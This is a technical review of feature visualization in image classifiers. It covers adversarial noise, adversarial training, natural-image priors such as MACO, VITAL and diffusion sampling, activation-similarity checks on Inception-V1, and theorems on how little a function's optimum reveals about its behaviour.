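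Crawford and colleagues tested how common these bugs are by training four more copies of a classifier from different random starts and measuring how much an attack on the original changed the copies' answers. About 40% of successful attacks had little effect on the copies when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3 of 255 brightness levels, but only 0.2% did when the limit was 8 levels. Attacks that affected the copies also tended to still work after random flips, crops and colour changes, whereas most attacks built to affect only one network did not. An unrestrained optimizer can make far larger changes than these, which suggests that much of its noise would affect other networks too.

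This doesn't show that the noise consists of real features, because Stevinson and colleagues found that interference can also carry over from one network to another. When the inputs to their toy networks were strongly correlated, separately trained networks arranged their concepts in almost the same way and 98% of attacks carried over. With uncorrelated inputs, the arrangements differed and only 5% of attacks carried over. The relabelling experiment doesn't settle the question either. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack activates interfering combinations of useful circuits, from which a new network could learn something about the real classes, but they did not test this.

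Better evidence would come from ordinary photographs. A real feature of dogs should appear, however faintly, more often in photographs of dogs than in other photographs, and removing it should lower the dog score. If the noise is interference, its parts should belong to other concepts that rarely appear together in ordinary photographs of dogs. Researchers could also reduce the overlap between concepts without changing the training data and see whether the noise goes away. Stevinson and colleagues did this in toy networks, but Gorton and Lewis had no way to control the overlap in a real one.

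The noise may well come from both real features and interference between concepts. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) describes small patterns that look meaningless on their own but are tied to larger ones that people recognize. A pattern could also be a real feature of dogs but get most of its effect on the score from overlap with other concepts. The relabelling experiments are good evidence that classifiers can learn from patterns people don't see, and the toy networks show that interference alone can make attacks possible. But none of these experiments measured how much real features and interference each contribute to an image optimized from noise.

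A result from a larger model looks more like interference. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about pictures. They altered pictures to change the model's answer from one class to another, then used an SAE to see which latents had changed. Usually hundreds had, and those that changed most had no clear relation to the target class. When they instead steered the model towards a class, 20 latents were enough to reproduce most of the effect. An altered picture that worked with one question also often failed with another.

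However, Rajaram and colleagues had trained the SAE on ordinary pictures and text. If it had no latent for a faint but useful texture, it might have represented that texture with a jumble of unrelated latents. They describe the result only briefly and give no exact counts, so it suggests interference but doesn't prove it.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training greatly reduces the noise. In each round, an attacker makes the worst small change it can find to every training picture, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. Features that the attacker can easily reverse stop being useful, so the network has to rely on patterns that take larger changes to alter, such as the shape of an ear. The gradient then points towards those patterns.

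Ilyas and colleagues worked this out mathematically for a simple classifier. Suppose, for example, that two measurements of a picture average (1, 0.1) for dogs and (−1, −0.1) for everything else, and that their variances are 1 and 0.01. The two measurements are equally informative, because the second differs a tenth as much between the classes but its standard deviation is also a tenth as large. The best ordinary classifier divides each average by its variance, which gives the weights (1, 10). Its gradient is therefore ten times larger along the second measurement, where dogs hardly differ from everything else.

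Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training makes this classifier act as if the variances were larger and more alike. If we simplify this by adding 1 to both variances, the weights become about (0.5, 0.1), and the gradient points almost exactly from the average non-dog towards the average dog. Adversarial training therefore brings the direction that best detects dogs (the filter) closer to the way dogs actually differ from non-dogs (the pattern).

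Gorton and Lewis instead attribute the clearer images to reduced superposition. With the same number of active latents, SAEs reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant ResNet18s more accurately than those of an ordinary ResNet18, which suggests that the resistant networks have fewer overlapping features. The clear images therefore fit both explanations of the noise.

Whichever is right, the images describe the resistant network and not the ordinary one, because adversarial training changes what a network learns. It also often has drawbacks. In experiments by Crawford and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on normal pictures from 94.1% to 87.8%.

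A recognizable image can also contain patterns that people don't see. Crawford and colleagues used a resistant network to make training pictures that should have contained only robust features, then trained an ordinary network on them. The new network withstood only 2.0% of attacks of 8 brightness levels, while the resistant network withstood 61.6%. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues had treated a similar gap as a sign that robust features alone don't make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues found instead that the new network had learned non-robust features from the pictures.

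Still, a recognizable image doesn't necessarily mean that the network's idea of a dog is close to a person's. There is some evidence that it is, since images optimized on resistant networks can also influence people's judgments and monkeys' brain activity. But Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) reported a much harder test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

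They took four attack-resistant classifiers and looked for images that two of them confidently labeled differently. For instance, one classifier might label an image a golden retriever while the other labeled it a race car. They searched through the inputs of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly, so the images contained object-like forms. This gave 1,008 images covering eight classes. Sixty people then judged the images by choosing between the two classes, with ten people judging each image.

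Each classifier matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better than chance even when all ten people agreed.

These figures are low partly because of the study's design. The two classifiers always chose opposite answers, so each person's answer matched exactly one of them, and the average across the four had to be about 50%. One classifier could still have matched people much more often than the others, but none did. In simulations where people's answers followed one of the classifiers, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

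This problem doesn't affect the results for 17 other attack-resistant classifiers, because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make the images. On average, these classifiers agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more resistant classifiers showed no sign of agreeing with people more. The images were still unusual, chosen because similar classifiers disagreed about them, so the gap could be much smaller on ordinary photographs.

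Reznik and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the limited range of adversarial training. It teaches a network to keep its answer stable when a natural picture changes slightly, by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels for their four classifiers. It doesn't directly constrain the network's answers on pictures further away, and an image optimized from noise may be very far from any natural picture. Reznik and colleagues also mention earlier experiments on smaller images, in which researchers changed the pixels directly to make two resistant networks disagree, and people often could not recognize anything in the results.

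## What do natural-image priors repair, and what do they add of their own?

Most of the priors that researchers use to get recognizable pictures from an ordinary network fit one formula. Let f(x) be the score of image x, and let p(x) be its probability under some model of what realistic images look like. The optimizer then looks for the image that maximizes

α·f(x) + log p(x),

where the number α sets how much the score counts against realism.

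Suppose image A is mostly noise, with a score of 10 and a log p of −50, and image B is a recognizable dog, with a score of 6 and a log p of −5. If α is 1, A totals −40 and B totals 1, so B wins. If α is 20, A totals 150 and B totals 115, so A wins. They tie at α = 11.25. Someone who saw only the winner would conclude that the direction detects dogs in the first case and noise in the second, although the network is the same. Nothing about the network determines the right α, and researchers often choose such settings by trying several and looking at the pictures.

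In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) interpret earlier methods as versions of this formula. Optimizing without a prior treats all images as equally probable, so log p(x) has no effect. Shrinking every pixel value slightly at each step amounts to assuming that p(x) is a bell curve around the average image.

For a classifier's outputs, their f(x) is the log of the probability that the network gives the target class, not the class's raw score. Raising the raw score for "hartebeest" may also raise the score for "impala", because the two antelopes look alike, but the log probability rises only if the "hartebeest" score rises relative to the other classes' scores. However, *Feature Visualization* warns that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the alternatives less likely, and that preventing this takes a very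 strong prior.

### Blurs, shifts and rotations

The weakest priors target the noise directly. Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The alternating row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has a total variation of 4, while the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, with one sharp edge, has a total variation of 1. Subtracting a multiple of this sum from the score discourages noise, but it also penalizes every edge. Blurring the image a little at each step has the same drawback. A bilateral filter does slightly better because it smooths areas of similar colour and preserves strong edges.

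The optimizer can also shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that it must raise the average score over many slightly different versions. A noise pattern that lines up with the network's grid may lose its effect when it moves by one pixel, while a dog's ear still looks like an ear. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* uses shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. Strictly speaking, this changes f(x) rather than p(x), though Nguyen and colleagues count it among the hand-made priors. It could also suppress a real response that depends on exact position.

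These methods make small patches of the image look more natural but do little to improve the image as a whole. Nguyen and colleagues describe images for "bell pepper" that contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. The network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin. Or it may have learned the whole shape, but adding another patch of skin may be easier for the optimizer than assembling a pepper pixel by pixel. We can't tell from the picture alone which explanation is right.

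### Optimizing in Fourier space

An image can also be written as a sum of waves, from broad ones that make up large areas of light and dark to fine ones that make up small details. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). In photographs, the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones.

*Feature Visualization* uses this by optimizing the waves instead of the pixels. Suppose the program stores each wave as w·z, with a larger w for broader waves, and changes only z. A step of gradient ascent then moves the wave w² times as far as it would without the scaling. A broad wave with w = 10 moves 100 times as far as a fine wave with w = 1 and the same gradient, so large shapes appear long before the noise builds up.

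This method doesn't add a log p(x) term or change the best possible image, but in practice the loop stops long before reaching that image. The method may therefore lead to a different peak, or it may only delay the noise. *Feature Visualization* leaves open which happens. If the method only delays the noise, the number of steps has a similar effect to α.

The delay isn't long enough for some newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used this approach to make images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and found that these images had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over a large set of photographs and optimizes only the phases, because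 people recognize objects mainly by phase.

In the formula, this amounts to giving every image with the average magnitudes the same log p and ruling out all others, so the value of α no longer matters. Fixing the magnitudes prevents the fine waves from dominating the image, but it doesn't determine which shapes appear. A photograph with its phases scrambled has the same magnitudes as the original but no recognizable objects. MACO can therefore still produce an unnatural picture, such as one that repeats the same eye many times.

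Fel and colleagues also add random noise and random crops during optimization, with the same trade-off as α. When they removed both, the class score rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the images became less like photographs of the class, as measured by the network's activations.

Fel and colleagues tested whether the images depended on the peculiarities of one network by showing them to six other classifiers. For images made with a ResNet, the other classifiers recognized the intended class 82–97% of the time with MACO, compared with 20–64% for the older Fourier method. This suggests that MACO removed many patterns that affect only one network. But a researcher may want to see those patterns, for instance to find a network's mistakes. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a misleading cue may require an image whose wave magnitudes are unlike those of photographs.

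### Matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes much more information from photographs. It optimizes an image until its activations have a similar distribution to those of a chosen set of reference images. For each channel, the method sorts the activations at all positions in the image and compares them with the sorted activations of the reference images. Suppose a channel that detects eyes has the activations 0, 0, 1 and 5 in a typical reference image, and 4, 4, 5 and 5 in an optimized image full of eyes. The differences are 4, 4, 4 and 0, so the mean squared difference is 12, and reducing it removes most of the eyes.

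Sorting discards the positions of the activations, so an image can have the right activation values in the wrong places. Görgün and colleagues report unrealistic structure in some results, including an image of a Persian cat.

The basic method uses reference images instead of maximizing f(x). For a class, the references are 50 random training photographs of that class. For a neuron inside the network, they are the image patches that activate it most, so the optimized image partly summarizes those patches and can include things that merely accompany what the neuron detects. To reduce this problem, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target neuron. Grass behind an animal may activate many channels, but the weighting removes it if it contributes nothing to a neuron that detects ears. When they applied these weights to the class "agaric",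 a kind of mushroom, the image showed mainly the cap and the colour of the spores. The unweighted image was easier to recognize as a mushroom, but it included parts that this classifier may not use.

Görgün and colleagues tested the images with CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to text. CLIP named the right class for 66.6% of the VITAL images made with a ResNet50, close to the 69.1% for real photographs and far above the 12.9% for MACO images. But VITAL copies activation statistics from photographs of the class, so we would expect its images to show a recognizable member of that class. A recognizable image isn't good evidence that the classifier relies on everything in it. When Görgün and colleagues chose the reference photographs without regard to the class or neuron, the images lost their coherence, so much of the content depends on that choice.

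Another of their tests shows how much a prior can lower the score. For 90 neurons inside the ResNet50, images made with MACO or the older Fourier method activated the neurons less, on average, than the 50 real images that activated them most, even though these methods are supposed to find stronger inputs than a dataset contains. VITAL's images activated the neurons somewhat more than the real images did.

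### Searching inside a generator

A stronger prior limits the search to images that another network can generate. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Its developers trained it on ImageNet photographs, both to reconstruct them from a classifier's activations and to make the results look real. When researchers use it to study a unit, the optimizer changes the code instead of the pixels. The gradient passes back from the unit to the picture, then through the generator to the code.

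Changing one number in the code changes many pixels in a coordinated way, so the optimizer can more easily produce a whole pepper. The pictures have natural colours and realistic overall shapes, but they vary little and look much like the top dataset examples. A later version makes the pictures more varied by adding a learned prior over codes and a little random noise at each step.

### Sampling instead of maximizing

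*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) changes the goal from finding one best image to finding a whole distribution of images. The distribution must have at least a chosen average score and otherwise stay as close as possible to natural images. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Under this KL-minimal principle, the best distribution is

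q(x) = p(x)·exp(βf(x)) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a higher target for the average score requires a larger β. To see why, let r be any other distribution. Its divergence from p, minus β times its average score, equals its divergence from q minus log Z. Since Z is the same for every r, the best choice is r = q.

Taking logarithms gives log q(x) = βf(x) + log p(x) − log Z, which is the earlier formula with β in place of α, but now we draw samples from q instead of looking for its peak. With images A and B, B is exp(45 − 4β) times as likely as A. At β = 10, B is about 148 times as likely, and at β = 12, A is about 20 times as likely. Near β = 11.25, both would appear among the samples, so a person would see that the direction responds to both, while maximizing would show only one.

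Sampling also avoids the problem that the most probable image in a distribution over many pixels can be very unlike typical samples, even when the prior is accurate. For example, if every pixel varies independently around grey according to a bell curve, the most probable image is uniformly grey, but random samples almost never look like that.

The paper uses the same formula to argue that hand-made penalties introduce a bias. Maximizing f(x) − λR(x), where R is a penalty, is the same as assuming that the probability of a natural image is proportional to exp(−λR(x)). If R is total variation, every edge makes an image less probable, and the most probable image is a single flat colour. Soft, smooth shapes in an optimized image might then come from what the direction responds to or from the penalty.

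According to the paper, top dataset examples have their own bias because a cutoff admits many images that barely pass and excludes others that barely miss. In a two-dimensional toy problem, a cutoff with an average score of 7 gave a distribution 0.62 away from the natural one on a scale from 0 to 1, while the KL-minimal distribution with the same average was 0.51 away.

EnergyDPS applies the principle to real images using a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. The method adds guidance at each step.

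1. Predict the finished image from the current noisy one.
2. Compute the score of the predicted image and its gradient with respect to the noisy image.
3. Remove some of the noise as usual, then move the image slightly in the direction of the gradient.

The size of the extra movement depends on β. Under certain conditions, the method provably samples from q, with the diffusion model used in place of p(x).

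On 100 latents from an SAE variant trained on the image network DINOv3, EnergyDPS images scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO images at similar activations. People also found the concepts clearer in the EnergyDPS images. However, a diffusion model trained on photographs would tend to produce good-looking images for any latent, so image quality is weak evidence that the images are faithful to the network.

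The samples for one latent in a real network show how α can determine what the latent appears to mean. At lower activations, they contained green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court, and often no ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared consistently while the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the strongest samples would probably call this a tennis-ball latent and miss its weaker response to courts.

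### SAE latents inside an image generator

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) studies a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, instead of using one as a prior for another network. The model works on a compressed version of the image, so the optimizer changes that version and a decoder turns the result into a picture. Because a latent may have different roles early and late as the model removes noise, the researchers first find up to three stages at which it is most often among the strongest latents, then make a separate picture for each stage.

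The compressed values normally lie between about −3 and 3, and larger ones produce glaring, oversaturated pictures. The objective therefore penalizes values outside this range and, for SAE latents, also penalizes departures from the usual average and spread. Random shifts and rotations help here too, as does damping high frequencies in the gradient, but blurring the gradient worsened the results for SAE latents.

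The most important part of the prior was the starting image, which the researchers made by steering the model along the latent's direction while it generated a picture. When they started from random noise instead, they got only noise for every latent they tested. The starting image affects which peak the optimizer reaches, even though it doesn't add a penalty to the objective.

For latent 9984, the optimized pictures showed strokes from the top left to the bottom right. The top dataset examples shared this diagonal composition but had no object in common. The steered images had no consistent diagonal, so the strokes probably came from the optimization and not from its starting point. The strongest picture activated the latent at 10.6, compared with a usual maximum of 3 to 4. For latent 10331, two stages gave human figures, but the third gave plain images resembling the starting image, which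 suggests the optimizer hardly changed anything there.

The researchers chose these settings by eye and kept a change only if the pictures looked better. For example, stronger shifts and rotations turned a muddy texture for latent 14 into something like cables. The latent's dataset examples also contain cables, so interpreting it as a cable latent may well be right. But choosing settings this way favours recognizable objects, even when a latent responds to a muddy texture.

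### Whose knowledge does the picture show?

A weak prior leaves artifacts in the picture, while a strong one can add details that do not come from the studied network. Suppose a unit responds only to fur. A patch of fur on a blank background and a complete dog both score 6, but their log p values under a generator are −30 and −5, because photographs of fur usually include an animal. The optimization then favors the dog for every value of α, although the unit responds only to its fur. The picture would look just as convincing if the unit responded to whole dogs.

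Görgün et al. and Fel et al. both avoid generators for this reason, though VITAL's reference images can bring in the same kind of outside knowledge. A strong prior can also hide patterns that a network relies on. If a pattern is faint and looks like noise to people, a generator trained to make realistic photographs may be unable to draw it clearly. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that its prior may miss such patterns.

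In one experiment in the same paper, the researchers guided the diffusion model with both an SAE latent and a text description of a great white shark. As they increased the match with the text, the pictures changed completely, while the latent's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. They present this as a warning against mixing a task into the objective. The result also shows that very different pictures can activate the latent almost equally, so the choice between them depends on something other than the latent.

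One response to the problem is to compare several priors and trust only what appears under all of them. When researchers replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces, average image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They concluded that an explanation depends on the prior used to produce it. It would have been more useful to test whether people drew different conclusions about the same latents. The priors also need to be independent. MACO, VITAL and EnergyDPS can all draw on ImageNet, so something common in its photographs could appear in all three sets of pictures. Agreement between MACO and a generator is still fairly good evidence, because the average wave magnitudes MACO uses contain no information about particular objects.

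Keeping the prior fixed while changing the direction also helps, because anything that appears for every direction probably comes from the prior. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* describes an artifact found this way. One steered starting image seemed to show a house, but the same shape appeared for unrelated channels with the same random seed.

Nguyen and colleagues kept the generator fixed and trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped. Images optimized for this classifier had the swapped colours, even though the generator had learned from normal photographs. The generator could therefore depart from its training data when optimizing for the studied network required it.

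Keeping the prior fixed doesn't solve the fur problem, however. A unit for fur might produce a picture of a whole dog, and a unit for tree bark might produce a whole tree. The units cause the difference between the pictures, but the generator still supplies most of what each one shows.

Results that go against the prior are easier to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues optimized images to make a captioning model produce "A bird is sitting on a branch". They got branches without birds, even though a generator trained on ImageNet can draw birds well. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph, the model still described a bird.

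The remaining reply is to start from a real photograph and exaggerate whatever in it activates the direction. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) does this without a generator by maximizing

f(x) − λ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖,

where x₀ is the photograph and g gives the activations at an early layer of the studied network. The second term keeps the new image close to the original as that layer represents it. If λ is too small, new objects appear all over the picture, and if it is too large, hardly anything changes. Measuring the distance in pixels instead gives faint patterns spread across the image.

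Accentuation is useful for explaining particular mistakes. A classifier had labelled a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, and accentuating "truck" showed that the classifier had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the truck's side. Most of the accentuated image comes from the photograph, so a person can compare the two to see what the optimizer changed.

A change in a photograph doesn't prove that the feature was there to begin with. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, parts of the picture began to look like a bus, even though the iguana had strongly lowered the school-bus score. Conversely, a photograph that already shows the feature perfectly may hardly change. *Feature Accentuation* therefore adds a map of which areas of the original photograph contributed to the score, and shows the changes only there. The map's scale is based on many photographs,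 so a picture with no relevant areas can come out blank. The map removes the bus-like parts from the iguana picture, but it also makes the explanation depend on the method used to compute the map.

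## Does the network process optimized images as it processes real ones?

An optimized image can look like a photograph to a person and still activate a network very differently from one. It can explain how the network recognizes cats in ordinary use only if it raises the cat score in the same way that photographs of cats do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this by comparing the activations that visualizations and photographs produce in each layer of a standard classifier. In most layers, the activations for visualizations of a class were no closer to those for photographs of that class than the activations for unrelated photographs were. They also built networks with misleading visualizations, and proved theorems about how little can be learned about a function from its highest point.

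### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues studied the last layer of the image classifier Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). Each unit in that layer stands for one class, so they knew which photographs a visualization should resemble. They picked 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random, made 10 visualizations of each with the method from *Feature Visualization*, and ran them through the network alongside photographs that it classified correctly.

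To compare two images, they ranked a layer's activations for each image from strongest to weakest and measured how well the rankings agreed. For example, suppose a layer has units for paws, whiskers, sky, wheels and wings. A photograph of a cat activates them at 9, 7, 3, 1 and 0, and a cat visualization activates them at 40, 2, 1, 25 and 30. The photograph's ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the visualization's are 1, 4, 5, 3, 2. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 18, so Spearman's rank correlation is

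1 − 6 × 18 / (5 × 24) = 0.1.

The real image and the visualization both activate the paw unit most, but their activations are otherwise mostly different, and the correlation between them is only 0.1. Multiplying all the visualization's activations by 100 wouldn't change the correlation, so a low value doesn't simply mean that the visualization activates everything more strongly.

A raw correlation is hard to interpret on its own, because even two photographs of cats differ in many ways. Geirhos and colleagues therefore put the results on a scale. If a is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, b the average between photographs of different classes, and s the average between visualizations and photographs of the same class, the scaled similarity is

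(s − b) / (a − b).

A value of 1 means a cat visualization resembles cat photographs as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. With a = 0.6, b = 0.1 and s = 0.1, the value is 0.

The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of Inception-V1, and the similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues found the same pattern with two other measures, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation.

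Low similarity in the earliest layers need not matter much, since a good picture of a cat could have unusual edges and colours. But similarity stayed low in later layers whose units, according to Olah and colleagues, respond to parts of objects. If the network recognizes cats in photographs partly by their paws and ears, a faithful visualization should activate the units for paws and ears too. The rise in similarity near the end of the network is weaker evidence for the method than it may seem, because the optimizer directly raises the activation of a unit in the last layer. That unit depends on the layers just before it, so their activations have to somewhat resemble those for real images, whatever features the optimizer uses.

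A reviewer asked whether the visualizations scored low only because they are unlike the photographs the network learned from. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed a and b with two other collections. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the same classes, on which standard classifiers lose about 10–15% of their accuracy, and NINCO contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other much more than the visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs.

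This makes mild unfamiliarity an unlikely explanation, but the test compares unfamiliar photographs only with each other. Two photographs of an unfamiliar animal could both activate an odd set of units and still match. Comparing cats from ImageNet-V2 with cats from the original ImageNet would have been a closer parallel. Geirhos and colleagues also accept that visualizations may be much further from ordinary photographs than NINCO is. Even if this distance explains the low scores, the visualizations don't show how the network handles ordinary photographs.

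### What could a low score mean?

The experiment covers one network, ten classes, units in the last layer and one visualization method. It would be harder to run on a hidden unit, which has no label we could use to choose photographs to compare with the visualization. We could use the unit's top dataset examples, but these may have little in common.

The measure may also exaggerate the mismatch because it compares activations position by position. Photographs of animals often show one animal near the middle, while a visualization may scatter several partial copies. The same detectors could then be active in different places, which would lower the correlation. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would separate differences in layout from differences in content.

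The comparison also gives equal weight to units that have nothing to do with the class. Many photographs of cows contain grass, so they activate grass detectors. A visualization with no grass would score lower, even if the cow unit ignores grass. Weighting each channel by how much it contributes to the class score, as Görgün and colleagues do in VITAL, could correct for this. Neither problem seems likely to reduce the score to 0 across two thirds of a network, but the experiment doesn't measure how much each contributes.

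Optimized images can look unnatural even when they activate a unit only about as strongly as real photographs do, so stopping the optimizer earlier doesn't necessarily help. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers stopped the optimization as soon as a unit was about as active as it is on its strongest photographs. The resulting images looked no more natural than normal visualizations, had much less colour contrast, and hardly resembled meaningful features.

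Two images can produce similar activations in a layer even if the output depends on different parts of those activations, so high similarity would also leave open whether the network processes the images the same way. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) addresses this problem in feature attribution, where researchers alter parts of an image to find out which ones matter to a prediction. It measures how close the altered image's activations stay to the original's in each layer, but treats this only as evidence about geometry and uses a separate intervention to test what the output depends on. A similar test for visualizations would be to switch off the channels that matter most for recognizing cats in photographs and see whether the cat visualization's score falls as much as the photographs' scores do.

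Geirhos and colleagues describe a misleading image that would pass their check. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A visualization showing realistic cows on grass would activate the network much as the training photographs do, although the cows are irrelevant to the unit. A strong prior could easily produce such an image. The check can therefore detect unfaithful visualizations, but an image that passes may still be misleading.

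### Can other methods pass?

*Feature Accentuation* ran a version of the check on the same network. The researchers accentuated 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes, each towards its own class. They did this at five strengths of the penalty that keeps early-layer activations close to those of the original photograph. They then compared each result with photographs of the same class other than its original.

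Conventional visualizations again had low similarity to photographs in most layers. With a suitable penalty, the accentuated images resembled photographs of the class more closely, on average, than those photographs resembled each other, which would be a score above 1 on Geirhos and colleagues' scale. Without the penalty, the network processed the images more like conventional visualizations. With a very strong penalty, similarity was excellent in early layers but worse in later ones. Starting from a photograph is therefore not enough to make the network process an image like a real one, and neither is matching the photograph as closely as possible in the early layers.

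The result is encouraging because the similarity continued into later layers even though the penalty applied to only one early layer. But every image began as a photograph that the network already classified correctly. An unaltered photograph would score about 1 without revealing anything about the unit, so the check doesn't measure how informative an image is. A score above 1 probably means that exaggeration strengthens what members of a class share, so that their individual differences count for less. It doesn't mean the image is better than a photograph. A harder test would be to accentuate photographs towards a different class, such as an iguana towards "school bus", and compare the results with photographs of school buses.

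In the first of two related comparisons on newer networks, Görgün and colleagues fed class visualizations back into the network that had produced them to see whether it would assign them to the intended class.

| Network | Fourier method | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3% | 29.4% | 99.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1% | 66.1% | 100.0% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3% | 44.3% | 99.8% |

The low figures are surprising because the Fourier method and MACO both optimize images to raise the target class's score. But optimization can raise another class's score even more, and Görgün and colleagues found that irrelevant content in the images seemed to cause misclassifications. If a classifier assigns its own "candle" visualization to another class, it is not processing the image as it would a typical photograph of a candle.

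The second comparison used a plot of the last hidden layer's activations for five dog breeds. The photographs formed five separate clusters. The images made with the Fourier method all fell on one spot away from every cluster, while the VITAL images fell near the centres of the right clusters. This suggests that the mismatch can extend to the end of a network, although reducing a high-dimensional space to two dimensions can distort distances. VITAL's success is less surprising, since its objective is to match the activations of real photographs in several layers.

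### Networks with misleading visualizations

The layer-by-layer check followed from an earlier finding by Geirhos and colleagues that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations show almost anything. In one modified version of Inception-V1, the visualizations of units in the last layer showed pictures such as the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a modified ResNet-50, all 512 units of one layer had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

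The modified networks also behaved normally on less familiar photographs. On NINCO, the altered Inception-V1 gave the same answer as the original 98.6% of the time, and the altered ResNet-50 always did. Geirhos and colleagues could also manipulate a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, and visualizations that started from a photograph instead of noise. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2025) shows how to change visualizations without altering a network's architecture, and proposes a defence that helped recover the true ones.

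These demonstrations matter mainly when the person inspecting a network doesn't trust the person who built it, as in some audits, since they don't mean that ordinary training produces deceptive visualizations. They also prove that a network's responses to optimized images and to photographs can be entirely unrelated, so any connection between the two in an ordinary network must come from its training. The check on the unmodified Inception-V1 suggests that this connection is weaker than many researchers had assumed.

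### What a peak doesn't reveal

Geirhos and colleagues then asked what one would have to know about a unit for its visualization to be a reliable guide. Suppose a unit has a single input x between 0 and 1. Optimizing in both directions finds its lowest score, 0, at x = 0 and its highest score, 1, at x = 1. The unit might compute x or x²⁰. At x = 0.9 the first gives 0.90 and the second gives 0.12, so the same two optimized inputs fit a unit that responds strongly at 0.9 and one that hardly responds there.

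In the formal version, a visualization gives the user the inputs where a function f is lowest and highest, along with its values there. The user then has to predict f(x) for other inputs. A user who always guesses the midpoint of those two values is off by at most half the range. The main theorem is that, for neural networks in general, no way of using this information can guarantee a smaller maximum error.

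The proof takes two functions that share all four facts but differ as much as possible in between. On the interval from 0 to 1, these are

f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) and f₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x).

The first function stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs to 1, while the second climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Both functions are simple enough to need only one hidden unit.

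Geirhos and colleagues repeated the argument for functions the user knows more about. In the table, "no" means that, apart from a few special cases, every function has a counterpart of the same kind with the same visualization, and the user's predictions must fail for at least one such function.

| What the user knows about f | Can the user predict f(x), exactly or to a chosen accuracy? | Can the user tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
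|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that fits its data as well as possible | No | No |
| Its steepness never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No |
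| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Good training doesn't help by itself, because we can invent a dataset for either f₁ or f₂ that the function fits as well as possible. The user would need to know something about the actual data. Convexity helps only a little, since x and x²⁰ are both convex but differ by 0.78 at x = 0.9.

A limit on steepness helps if it is strict. In the one-input example, a function with L = 1 has to climb evenly from 0 to 1, so it must be f(x) = x. With L = 2, both f₁ and f₂ are possible again. Image classifiers can be extremely steep, as adversarial examples show. Networks trained to resist attacks tend to have a lower L, but Geirhos and colleagues managed to manipulate one, which suggests that its L was not low enough.

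Even two different affine functions can have the same optimized inputs. If x₁ and x₂ each range from 0 to 1, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₂ both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0). At (1, 1), however, the first is 1 and the second is 0. The optimizer pushes both x₁ and x₂ to their limits, so the result doesn't show which one the function depends on.

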